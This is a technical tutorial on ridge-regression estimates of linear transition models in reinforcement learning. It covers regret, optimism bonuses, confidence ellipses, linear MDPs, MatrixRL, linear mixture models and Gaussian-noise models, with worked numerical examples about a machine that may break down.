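# Ridge Regression for Linear Transition Models and the Elliptical Potential Lemma in Reinforcement Learning

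## The learning problem and how its errors are counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward by acting in an environment whose behaviour it does not know in advance. One way to learn is to estimate a transition model, the probability law of the next state given the current state and action. When that law is linear in known features, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large parameters) estimates it and gives a width that measures the estimate's uncertainty in each direction. The elliptical potential lemma, an inequality from linear algebra, bounds the total of these widths over many rounds. Ridge regression and the lemma together bound how much reward an agent loses while learning.

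That loss is the regret, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with the likelihood-based risk functions of classical statistical inference. A learner can have low regret even if its model is poor in states it never needs to visit.

### Decision processes and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as an episodic Markov decision process. An episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent observes a state $s_h$, picks an action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state from the transition model $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h,a_h)$, which depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state and step.

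Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, attach two functions to each policy. The value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both lie between 0 and $H$. The Bellman equation ties them together, working backwards from $V_{H+1}^\pi = 0$:

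$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^\pi(s'), \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = Q_h^\pi(s,\pi_h(s)).$$

For the best policy, the second equation becomes $V_h^\star(s) = \max_a Q_h^\star(s,a)$. If the agent knows the rewards, the only unknown on the right side of the first equation is the sum. This sum is the expected value of the next state, which we write as $[P_hV_{h+1}](s,a)$.

For example, a machine is good, worn or broken, and each day its owner can run it or repair it. Running it earns a reward of 1 when it is good, 0.5 when it is worn and 0 when it is broken. Repairing it earns 0. An episode lasts two days, and the transition model is the same on both days.

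| State | Action | Reward | Next: good | Next: worn | Next: broken | $Q_1^\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.550 |
| good | repair | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.900 |
| worn | run | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| worn | repair | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.725 |
| broken | run | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| broken | repair | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.550 |

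The last column comes from the Bellman equation. Day two is the last day, so the owner runs the machine and the three states are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. On day one, repairing a broken machine is worth $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, while running it is worth $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. The best policy repairs a broken machine on day one and runs it in every other case.

### Regret

An owner who knows the table has nothing to learn. One who does not will make mistakes, and regret adds up their cost. If the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, starting from state $s^{(k)}$, its expected loss in that episode is $\ell_k = V_1^\star(s^{(k)}) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s^{(k)})$. Its regret over $K$ episodes is the total of these losses:

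$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_K.$$

Suppose every episode starts with a broken machine. An owner who always runs it loses $0.55 - 0.20 = 0.35$ per episode, so the regret is $0.35K$ and the average loss never falls. An owner who makes that mistake in only $\sqrt{K}$ of the $K$ episodes has regret $0.35\sqrt{K}$, which averages 0.035 per episode after 100 episodes and 0.0035 after 10,000. Regret is sublinear when, as in this second case, $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$ tends to zero. The owner can keep making mistakes forever, provided they become rare or the loss from each one shrinks toward zero.

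The total reward in an episode is at most $H$, so regret is at most $HK$, and a regret bound is useful only if it is smaller than that. Papers define $T$ differently. Jin and colleagues use it for the number of steps, $T = KH$, and so does *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) uses it for the number of episodes. From here on, $T$ means $KH$.

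### From tables to features

An agent can learn the transition model by counting how often each next state follows each state-action pair and using the frequencies as probabilities. This works well for three states, but a visit to one pair gives no information about any other, so the agent has to estimate the probabilities for each pair separately.

No algorithm can avoid this. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) state in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least the smaller of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ and $HK$, up to a constant. The first is smaller only when $K$ exceeds $SAH$. If a state consists of twenty yes-or-no facts, there are about a million states, and with two actions and ten steps per episode, $SAH$ is about 21 million. With fewer episodes than that, no algorithm can guarantee better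 than the trivial bound, up to a constant. If the states are continuous, the agent may never see the same one twice.

A feature map offers a way for rows to share data. It is a known function $\phi$ that turns a state and action into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the assumption of a linear MDP is that

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\, \mu_{h,i}(s'),$$

where the $\mu_{h,i}$ are $d$ unknown measures over next states. Jin and colleagues also require the reward to be linear in $\phi$, which matters less if the agent knows the rewards already. The machine fits this pattern with $d = 2$:

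$$\phi(\text{good, repair}) = (1,\,0), \qquad \phi(\text{good, run}) = (0.5,\,0.5),$$
$$\phi(\text{worn, repair}) = (0.75,\,0.25), \qquad \phi(\text{worn, run}) = (0.25,\,0.75),$$
$$\phi(\text{broken, repair}) = (0.5,\,0.5), \qquad \phi(\text{broken, run}) = (0,\,1).$$

The first unknown measure puts probabilities $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ on good, worn and broken, and the second puts $(0, 0.4, 0.6)$. Every row of the table is a mixture of these two. Running a good machine and repairing a broken one have the same features, so an owner who has often run a good machine can predict what repairing a broken one would do without having tried it.

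The saving is larger when the agent needs only expected values. With day-two values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the expected next value is 0.9 under the first measure and 0.2 under the second, so $[P_1V_2](s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top(0.9,\,0.2)$ for all six rows. A regression would have to estimate only these two numbers instead of the whole table.

The linear model is formally as general as a table, because giving each state-action pair its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, recovers the table with $d = SA$. The agent benefits only if someone has found a feature vector that is both short and correct. If the true transition law differs from a linear one by up to $\zeta$ in total variation distance, the bound of Jin and colleagues gains an extra term of order $\zeta dHT$, up to logarithms. This term grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average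 loss vanishes.

### Exploration, exploitation and optimism

Even with good features, a learner still has to choose which actions to try. Suppose an owner keeps a table, has only ever run the broken machine, and always takes the action with the best record. Running the machine has a modest record and repairing it has none, so the owner may keep running it and losing 0.35 per episode. Exploitation means using the action that looks best on current evidence, and exploration means trying another action to learn more.

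Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, illustrate the dilemma with a slot machine that has two levers. After five pulls each, the left lever has paid 4 dollars on average and the right one 2. Five pulls are few, and the right lever may have been unlucky. (A problem like this, in which actions do not affect later states, is a bandit problem, the case $H = 1$.)

If an agent explores at random in a fixed fraction of rounds, its regret grows linearly. When the true averages are 4 and 2 dollars, an agent that picks a random lever in a tenth of its rounds loses about 10 cents a round on average, however much it has learned. It could instead explore for a while and then commit to one lever, but the best time to stop exploring depends on the gap between the levers' averages, which it does not know.

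Another answer is optimism, which means acting as if the environment were as favourable as the data plausibly allow. With the levers, the agent adds to each average a bonus that shrinks with the number of pulls $n$, such as $10/\sqrt{n}$ dollars, and pulls the lever with the higher total. At five pulls each, the totals are 8.47 and 6.47, so the agent pulls left. If the left lever keeps averaging 4 dollars, its total falls to 6.43 after its seventeenth pull, and the agent tries the right lever again. The agent doesn't need random exploration, because the bonus of a neglected action stays the same while the others shrink.

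The reason this controls regret takes one line. Suppose each estimate $\hat m_a$ is within its bonus $b_a$ of the true mean $m_a$, and the agent picks the action $a$ with the largest $\hat m_a + b_a$. If $a^\star$ is the best action, then

$$m_{a^\star} \le \hat m_{a^\star} + b_{a^\star} \le \hat m_a + b_a \le m_a + 2b_a.$$

The loss in that round is at most twice the bonus of the action the agent took. The loss can therefore be large only if the agent was very uncertain about that action, and taking the action reduces that uncertainty.

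### Widths, ellipses and volume

In the tabular setting, the bonus depends on a visit count $n$. With features, there may be no count to use, because the agent may never have seen the exact feature vector before. Jamieson, in the University of Washington lecture *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, replaces $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a norm weighted by a matrix.

For a symmetric matrix $A$ with positive eigenvalues, the weighted norm of a vector $x$ is $\|x\|_A = \sqrt{x^\top A x}$. This is ordinary length when $A$ is the identity. In general, $A$ determines how much each direction contributes to the length. The width of a feature vector $\phi$ is $w = \|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, where $\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum \phi\phi^\top$ is the regularised covariance matrix and the sum runs over the data so far.

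With $\lambda = 1$, an owner who has repaired a good machine 24 times and run a broken one 3 times has a diagonal $\Lambda$ with entries 25 and 4. The width is $1/5$ in the direction $(1,0)$ and $1/2$ in the direction $(0,1)$, as it would be for counts of 25 and 4, because the penalty acts as one extra visit in each direction. For $(0.5, 0.5)$, which the owner has never observed, the width is $\sqrt{0.25/25 + 0.25/4} \approx 0.27$. Jin and colleagues interpret $1/w^2$ as the effective number of samples in a direction, which is about 14 here, compared with 1 in a tabular method.

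The same matrix $\Lambda$ defines an ellipse around the estimate $\hat\theta$, consisting of the parameters $\theta$ with $\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_\Lambda \le \beta$. For a suitable confidence radius $\beta$, these are the parameters that remain plausible given the data. In the example, the ellipse extends $0.2\beta$ from the centre along the first axis and $0.5\beta$ along the second, so it is narrower in the direction where the owner has more observations. For any $\theta$ in the ellipse, the prediction $\phi^\top\theta$ differs from $\phi^\top\hat\theta$ by at most $\beta w$.

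Suppose instead that the owner has only run a good machine, 16 times. All the data then lie in the direction $(0.5, 0.5)$, and $\Lambda$ has eigenvalue 9 along that diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it. The ellipse is therefore tilted, with half-length $\beta/3$ along the diagonal and $\beta$ perpendicular to it. The owner has a fair idea of the sum of the two unknown numbers but, beyond the penalty, no information about their difference. With more than two features, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid and the same reasoning applies.

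The ellipse has area $\pi\beta^2/\sqrt{\det\Lambda}$, where the determinant $\det\Lambda$ is the factor by which $\Lambda$ multiplies area. The matrix with 25 and 4 on its diagonal stretches a unit square into a 25 by 4 rectangle, so its determinant is 100. The ellipse's area is then $\pi\beta^2/10$, a tenth of what it would be with no data and the same $\beta$. One more observation of $(0,1)$, where the width is large, raises the determinant from 100 to 125, while one more of $(1,0)$ raises it only to 104. Observations in directions where the width is large make the determinant grow quickly, and the elliptical potential lemma uses this to limit how large the widths can be in total.

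### The chain of argument

The regret bounds follow from four steps. First, the agent estimates the unknown parameters from its past data by ridge regression. Second, the analysis shows that, with high probability, every prediction is off by at most $\beta w$. Third, the agent acts optimistically by adding $\beta w$ to each prediction as a bonus, which keeps its regret in each episode to at most about twice the sum of the bonuses it encounters. Fourth, the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these bonuses over all episodes.

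Krishnamurthy (2025) finds that the regret proofs for several classical optimistic bandit algorithms share a structure. They use probability only to show that a condition on the estimates holds with high probability, and the logarithmic regret bounds then follow from two short deterministic lemmas. For linear bandits, the Harvard course slides *LinUCB* give a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of actions. Longer episodes are harder because the regression has to predict values that are themselves estimated from the same data. Jin and colleagues warn that naively applying linear bandit methods gives regret exponential in the episode length $H$.

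## Linear transition models and their ridge-regression estimates

Ridge regression starts from pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ known features, and each $y_i$ is a number that follows

$$y_i = x_i^\top\theta^\star + \eta_i,$$

where $\theta^\star$ is an unknown parameter and the noise $\eta_i$ has mean zero given everything that happened before it. In reinforcement learning, $x_i$ usually describes a state and action, and $y_i$ is some number computed from the next state. Linear transition models differ mainly in which number that is.

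### The closed form

The ridge estimate $\hat\theta$ is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The gradient of this expression is $-2\sum_i x_i(y_i - x_i^\top\theta) + 2\lambda\theta$. Setting it to zero and collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

$$\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big)\theta = \sum_i y_ix_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta = \Lambda^{-1}b \quad\text{with}\quad b = \sum_i y_ix_i .$$

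The inverse always exists, because every eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ is at least $\lambda$. The penalty makes the estimate zero in any direction orthogonal to every $x_i$, where the data alone would not determine $\theta$.

Take $\lambda = 1$ and three observations: $x = (1,0)$ twice, with $y = 1$ and $y = 0$, and $x = (0,1)$ once, with $y = 1$. Then

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\theta = \begin{pmatrix}1/3\\1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

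Ordinary least squares would return the averages, $1/2$ and $1$. The penalty acts as one extra observation of zero in each direction, so it halves the estimate from one observation and reduces the estimate from two observations by a third. The widths along the axes are $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$ and $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$.

The features in this example are one-hot, meaning each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With one-hot features, $\Lambda$ is diagonal, with entries $n_j + \lambda$, where $n_j$ counts the observations of feature $j$. The estimate for feature $j$ is the sum of its $y$ values divided by $n_j + \lambda$. If each feature stands for one state-action pair, and $y$ is 1 when the machine breaks and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the number of breakdowns for that pair divided by $n_j + \lambda$. Counting frequencies in a table is therefore a special case of ridge regression,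 up to the small correction from $\lambda$.

### Adding one observation

An agent that acts and learns at the same time has to update its estimate constantly, and inverting a $d\times d$ matrix from scratch takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. The Sherman–Morrison formula avoids this. When an observation with features $x$ arrives,

$$(\Lambda + xx^\top)^{-1} = \Lambda^{-1} - \frac{\Lambda^{-1}x\,x^\top\Lambda^{-1}}{1+w^2}, \qquad w^2 = x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x .$$

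Multiplying the right side by $\Lambda + xx^\top$ verifies the formula. The product is $I + xx^\top\Lambda^{-1} - (1+w^2)\,xx^\top\Lambda^{-1}/(1+w^2)$, and the last two terms cancel, leaving $I$. The update needs only matrix-vector products, so it takes on the order of $d^2$ operations.

Applying the formula to $b + yx$ gives the new estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \frac{y - x^\top\hat\theta}{1+w^2}\,\Lambda^{-1}x .$$

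The estimate changes in proportion to the prediction error $y - x^\top\hat\theta$. Suppose we add a fourth observation, $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 1$, to the three above. The prediction was $1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6$, so the error is $1/6$, and $w^2$ is also $5/6$. The formula adds $\frac{1/6}{11/6}\,(1/3,\,1/2) = (1/33,\,1/22)$, so the new estimate is $(4/11,\,6/11)$. Solving the full system with $\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ and $b = (2,2)$ gives the same answer.

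The same formula shows how much the agent learns about the direction $x$ it has just observed. The squared width of $x$ falls from $w^2$ to $w^2/(1+w^2)$, here from $5/6$ to $5/11$. If $w$ was large, the new width is just below 1. If $w$ was already small, the width hardly changes.

### Shrinkage and noise

Substituting $y_i = x_i^\top\theta^\star + \eta_i$ into the closed form separates the error into two parts. Since $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top = \Lambda - \lambda I$,

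$$\hat\theta - \theta^\star = \underbrace{-\lambda\Lambda^{-1}\theta^\star}_{\text{shrinkage}} + \underbrace{\Lambda^{-1}\sum_i \eta_ix_i}_{\text{noise}} .$$

Suppose the true parameter in the three-observation example is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The noise in the observations was then $0.4$, $-0.6$ and $0.2$. Shrinkage contributes $(-0.6/3,\,-0.8/2) = (-0.2,\,-0.4)$ to the estimation error, and noise contributes $(-0.2/3,\,0.2/2) \approx (-0.067,\,0.1)$. Their sum is approximately $(-0.267,\,-0.3)$, which equals the estimate $(1/3,\,1/2)$ minus the true parameter.

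For a prediction in a direction $\phi$, both parts are at most a multiple of the width $w$ of $\phi$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, in the norm that $\Lambda^{-1}$ defines, gives

$$|\phi^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)| \;\le\; w\,\Big(\sqrt\lambda\,\|\theta^\star\| + \Big\|\sum_i\eta_ix_i\Big\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\Big) .$$

The bracket is the same for all directions, and only the width varies. A larger $\lambda$ increases the shrinkage term and reduces the noise term. The noise term is harder to bound because the agent chose its later $x_i$ after seeing the earlier noise. A bound on this term gives the confidence radius $\beta$.

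All of this assumes that $y$ is a number, but a transition produces a state, which may be a label such as "worn" or a vector of joint angles. Four families of models convert this state into a form that regression can use.

### An unknown core matrix

Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, describe the next state by features as well. Their algorithm MatrixRL assumes that

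$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top M\,\psi(s'),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known vector of $d$ numbers, $\psi(s')$ is a known vector of $d'$ numbers, and the $d\times d'$ core matrix $M$ is unknown. The law is the same at every step of an episode, so the agent can pool its data from all steps.

An obvious approach is to regress $\psi(s')$ on $\phi(s,a)$, but this estimates the wrong matrix. The average of $\psi(s')$ over next states is

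$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(s')^\top\mid s,a] = \sum_{s'}\phi(s,a)^\top M\psi(s')\,\psi(s')^\top = \phi(s,a)^\top M K_\psi, \qquad K_\psi = \sum_{s'}\psi(s')\psi(s')^\top .$$

The features $\psi$ enter twice, once because they determine how likely $s'$ is and once because they are the quantity being averaged. Yang and Wang cancel the extra factor by using $\psi(s')^\top K_\psi^{-1}$ as the target. Its mean is exactly $\phi(s,a)^\top M$, so the target is unbiased and the ridge estimate is

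$$\hat M = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_i \phi_i\,\psi_i^\top K_\psi^{-1}.$$

This amounts to $d'$ separate ridge regressions, one per column of $M$, which share the same $\Lambda$ and therefore the same widths. The agent can compute $K_\psi$ in advance from the known $\psi$, but this requires summing over all states. For large state spaces, Yang and Wang suggest approximating the sum by random sampling.

The machine from the previous section can serve as an example. Let $\psi(\text{good}) = (4,0)$, $\psi(\text{worn}) = (1,2)$ and $\psi(\text{broken}) = (0,3)$. With the core matrix $M = 0.2\,I$, the model reproduces the two measures $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4, 0.6)$. Repairing a good machine has $\phi = (1,0)$, so a correct target should average to the first row of $M$, which is $(0.2, 0)$. The average of the raw features is $0.8\,(4,0) + 0.2\,(1,2) = (3.4,\,0.4)$. Here

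$$K_\psi = \begin{pmatrix}17&2\\2&13\end{pmatrix},$$

and since $(3.4,\,0.4) = 0.2\,(17,\,2)$, multiplying by $K_\psi^{-1}$ recovers $(0.2,\,0)$.

If $\psi$ is one-hot, with one coordinate per state, then $K_\psi$ is the identity, so no correction is needed. The model then covers every linear MDP that has finitely many states and the same transition law at each step, and $M$ has one column per state. If $\phi$ is also one-hot, $M$ is the full transition table.

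### Linear MDPs: regressing values

A linear MDP drops the requirement that $\psi$ be known. The agent knows only $\phi$, and the $d$ measures $\mu_{h,i}$ are unknown. For any fixed function $V$ of the next state,

$$[P_hV](s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_V, \qquad (\theta_V)_i = \sum_{s'}\mu_{h,i}(s')\,V(s'),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the states are continuous. The agent can therefore regress $V(s')$ on $\phi(s,a)$ and estimate the $d$ numbers in $\theta_V$ without estimating the measures themselves. Jin and colleagues add the reward, which is also linear in $\phi$, to the target. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits reward plus estimated next value, and then uses the result to build the targets for the step before.

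Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the day-two values of a good, worn and broken machine are 1, 0.5 and 0. An owner has repaired a good machine four times and found it good three times and worn once, so the targets sum to 3.5. The owner has also run a broken machine three times and found it worn once and broken twice, so those targets sum to 0.5. Then $\Lambda$ has 5 and 4 on its diagonal, and $\hat\theta_V = (3.5/5,\;0.5/4) = (0.7,\;0.125)$. The true values are $(0.9, 0.2)$. For running a good machine, which the owner has never tried, the prediction is $0.5\times0.7 + 0.5\times0.125 \approx 0.41$, and the true value is 0.55.

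The owner could also have estimated the transition probabilities by ridge regression, one next state at a time, and then averaged the values. For running a good machine, the estimates are 0.3 for good, 0.225 for worn and 0.25 for broken. The expected value is $0.3 + 0.5\times0.225 \approx 0.41$ again. The two calculations always agree, because the ridge estimate is linear in its targets. Fitting values is thus a way of using an implied transition model without writing it down. Jin and colleagues express that model as

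$$\hat P_h(\cdot\mid s,a) = \sum_i c_i\,\delta_{s'_i}(\cdot), \qquad c_i = \phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i ,$$

where $\delta_{s'_i}$ is a unit of probability on the $i$-th observed next state.

With infinitely many states, this implied model cannot converge to the true law in total variation distance, which compares the probabilities that two laws give to every possible set of states. Suppose that the next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After 100 observations, the estimate puts all its weight on 100 points that have probability zero under the true law, and the same problem remains after any finite number of observations. As Jin and colleagues point out, the unknown measures have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so no algorithm, including ridge regression, can learn them fully from a finite sample.

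To plan, the agent needs only the expected value of the next state, which is an ordinary average for a fixed $V$. If $V(s') = s'$, the mean of 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.03, even though no draw repeats.

This argument needs a restriction on $V$. If $V$ equals 1 on the observed points and 0 everywhere else, the estimated expectation is about 1 and the true one is 0. An algorithm that computes its value function from the same data could in principle run into this problem. Jin and colleagues prevent it by keeping every value function in a small class, where a $d$-vector, a $d\times d$ matrix and a bonus size fully specify each function. Functions in this class cannot single out arbitrary observed points, but covering the whole class makes the confidence radius larger.

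Their proof uses linearity only through $[P_hV](s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_V$ for functions $V$ in this class, so a somewhat weaker assumption would suffice. But linear transitions are hard to avoid if features and policies are arbitrary. Suppose there are finitely many states, each with two actions that have different features, and for every policy the right side of the Bellman equation turns linear action-value functions into linear ones. Then the transition law must be linear. If two policies differ only in state $s_0$, and a linear action-value function differs by 1 between the actions they take there, then the right sides for the two policies differ by exactly $P_h(s_0\mid s,a)$. Both right sides are linear in $\phi$, so their difference is too.

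Value regression requires more computation than plain ridge regression. The parameter $\theta_V$ depends on $V$, which changes from one episode to the next, so the agent must keep its old transitions and recompute all their targets. Jin and colleagues find that evaluating the new value function at every past next state dominates the running time, which grows as $d^2AK$ per step for $A$ actions, even with the Sherman–Morrison update. Because the value function is itself an estimate, the prediction error also includes the expected error of the values one step later, in addition to shrinkage and noise.

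### Mixtures of known models and value-targeted regression

In a linear mixture model, the agent knows $d$ complete transition laws and has to learn how to weight them:

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^d\theta^\star_j\,P_j(s'\mid s,a).$$

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives queueing networks as an example. If the time step is short, a network's transition probabilities are almost linear in its unknown arrival and processing rates.

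Value-targeted regression judges the weights by how well they predict the value of the next state. Given a value function $V$, the agent computes the expected next value under each known law,

$$X_j = \sum_{s'}P_j(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad j = 1,\dots,d,$$

and regresses $y = V(s')$ on the vector $X$. Since $\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a] = X^\top\theta^\star$, this is ridge regression with $X$ in place of $\phi$, and $\hat\theta = \Lambda^{-1}b$ with $\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum XX^\top$ and $b = \sum yX$.

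Suppose the machine's maker publishes one transition table for light use and one for heavy use. After a good machine runs, the probabilities that it is good, worn or broken are $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ under light use and $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ under heavy use. If the owner's use is an equal mixture of the two, the true row is $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, as before. With values 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three states, the features are $X = (0.75,\,0.35)$. If the machine turns out worn, then $y = 0.5$, and the owner adds $XX^\top$ to $\Lambda$ and $0.5X$ to $b$.

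In both the linear MDP and the mixture model, the regression target is the value of the next state. The linear MDP's parameter $\theta_V$ changes whenever $V$ changes, while the mixture model's parameter $\theta^\star$ is the same for every $V$ because $V$ enters through the features. Ayoub and colleagues can therefore leave each old observation computed with the value function in use at the time, and store only running totals of $\Lambda$ and $b$.

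The targets come from value estimates, which are wrong, especially early on. These errors add no bias of their own, because the equation $\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a] = X^\top\theta^\star$ holds for any $V$ that the agent fixed before it saw the next state. The choice of $V$ does affect which directions of $\theta^\star$ the agent can learn from the data. If $V$ gives every state the same value $c$, then $X = (c,\dots,c)$ and the observation is informative only about the sum of the weights. The owner then learns nothing about whether use is light or heavy, but the prediction under this $V$ is the same either way.

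Ayoub and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because the model does not have to fit details of the environment that are irrelevant to reward. They add that regressing a single number is easier than fitting a distribution over high-dimensional observations, and that the squared error in value is closely related to the quantity that bounds the regret. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games, also trains its model on values, but without optimism.

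The method discards information because the regression treats next states with the same value identically. Ayoub and colleagues conjecture that also predicting the next state would not improve the worst-case regret, but they think some combination of the two could plausibly do better in particular environments. Their theory cannot settle this because it compares only upper bounds on worst-case regret.

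MatrixRL is a mixture model in which each product $\phi_i(s,a)\psi_j(s')$ is a known law and each entry of $M$ is a weight. These products need not be probability distributions, which is one reason Ayoub and colleagues allow the $P_j$ to take negative values. Tabular models are also mixtures, where each $P_j$ is 1 at a single combination of state, action and next state and 0 elsewhere. Mixtures and linear MDPs generalise the tabular model in different ways. A mixture with $d = 1$ can be any single known law, and a linear MDP may need as many features as there are states to express it. Conversely, a linear MDP with infinitely many states can have measures that no finite list of known laws would cover.

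### Vector states with Gaussian noise

In robotics and control, the state is often a vector of $m$ physical quantities such as positions and speeds, and the agent can regress the next state directly. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, study the model

$$s' = W\phi(s,a) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

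with known features $\phi$ and an unknown $m\times d$ matrix $W$. The ridge estimate minimises $\sum_i\|W\phi_i - s'_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Its closed form is

$$\hat W = \Big(\sum_i s'_i\,\phi_i^\top\Big)\Lambda^{-1},$$

which is one ridge regression for each coordinate of the state, again with a shared $\Lambda$.

The model is linear in $W$ but can be highly nonlinear in the state. For example, a pendulum's next angular velocity depends on its current angular velocity, the sine of its angle and the motor's torque. If $\phi$ lists these three quantities, only their coefficients are unknown. Kakade and colleagues do not require $\phi$ to be smooth and allow it to have infinitely many entries.

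The linear quadratic regulator, the standard model of linear control theory, is the case in which $\phi(s,a)$ is the state followed by the action. Then $W$ has two blocks, $W = (A\;\;B)$, and the next state is $As + Ba$ plus noise. A cost that is quadratic in the state and action replaces the reward. Kakade and colleagues note that such models rarely describe a system well except near a particular operating point. They add that random exploration is enough to learn these models efficiently, but is unlikely to be enough for more complex nonlinear systems.

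A Gaussian with known variance is determined by its mean, so here the agent can learn the entire transition law, even with infinitely many states. The Gaussian assumption fixes the shape of the law in advance, so this does not contradict the result for linear MDPs. The assumption fails for a machine that either keeps running or breaks down, because a single Gaussian cannot represent two separate outcomes.

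The expected next value is no longer linear in the unknown parameter, because it averages $V$ over a Gaussian whose mean depends on that parameter, and $V$ can have any shape. The noise limits how much an error in the mean can change this expectation. If two such Gaussians have means that differ by $\Delta$, their total variation distance is at most $0.4\,\|\Delta\|/\sigma$. An error of $0.1\sigma$ in the mean therefore changes the expectation of a function between 0 and $H$ by at most $0.04H$, even if the function has jumps.

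### Counting the unknowns

| Model | Known | Unknown | Regression | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core matrix | $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(s')$ | matrix $M$ | $\psi(s')^\top K_\psi^{-1}$ on $\phi$ | $d\,d'$ |
| Linear MDP | $\phi(s,a)$ | $d$ measures over next states | $V(s')$ on $\phi$ | $dS$ for $S$ states, possibly infinite; $d$ for each $V$ |
| Linear mixture | $d$ transition laws | $d$ weights | $V(s')$ on $X$ | $d$ |
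| Gaussian noise | $\phi(s,a)$ and $\sigma$ | matrix $W$ | $s'$ on $\phi$ | $m\,d$ |

These counts are for a single transition law. Jin and colleagues allow a different law at each step of the episode, which multiplies their count by $H$.

With 1,000 states and two actions, a full transition table has about two million entries. A linear MDP with ten features has 10,000 unknown numbers, a core matrix with ten features on each side has 100, and a mixture of ten transition laws has 10. The models with fewer unknowns require more prior knowledge. The mixture, for example, requires ten known tables of two million entries each. The meaning of $d$ also differs between models. MatrixRL with ten features on each side has $d = 10$ in its own notation but $d = 100$ when rewritten as a mixture, so regret bounds in terms of $d$ are not directly comparable between models.

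### When the fitted law is not a probability distribution

Ridge regression does not constrain its estimate of the transition law to be a probability distribution. In the linear MDP example above, the estimated probabilities for running a good machine were 0.3, 0.225 and 0.25, which sum to only 0.775 because the penalty shrinks the estimates toward zero.

Estimates can also be negative. Suppose, with $\lambda = 1$, that an owner has repaired a good machine four times and always found it good the next day. The owner has also run a good machine four times and found it good once, worn once and broken twice. In the model, running a good machine is halfway between repairing a good one and running a broken one. Predicting the effect of running a broken machine therefore requires extrapolation, which gives each of the four repairs a weight of $-1/11$. The estimated probabilities are $-0.14$ for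 good, 0.23 for worn and 0.45 for broken.

Neither defect invalidates the method. The bound on the prediction error holds whether or not the estimate is a distribution, and the width reflects the extrapolation, at 0.74 for running a broken machine. MatrixRL also clips its estimated values to the range from 0 to $H$. An invalid estimate is more of a problem for an agent that simulates future states, since it cannot sample states with negative probabilities.

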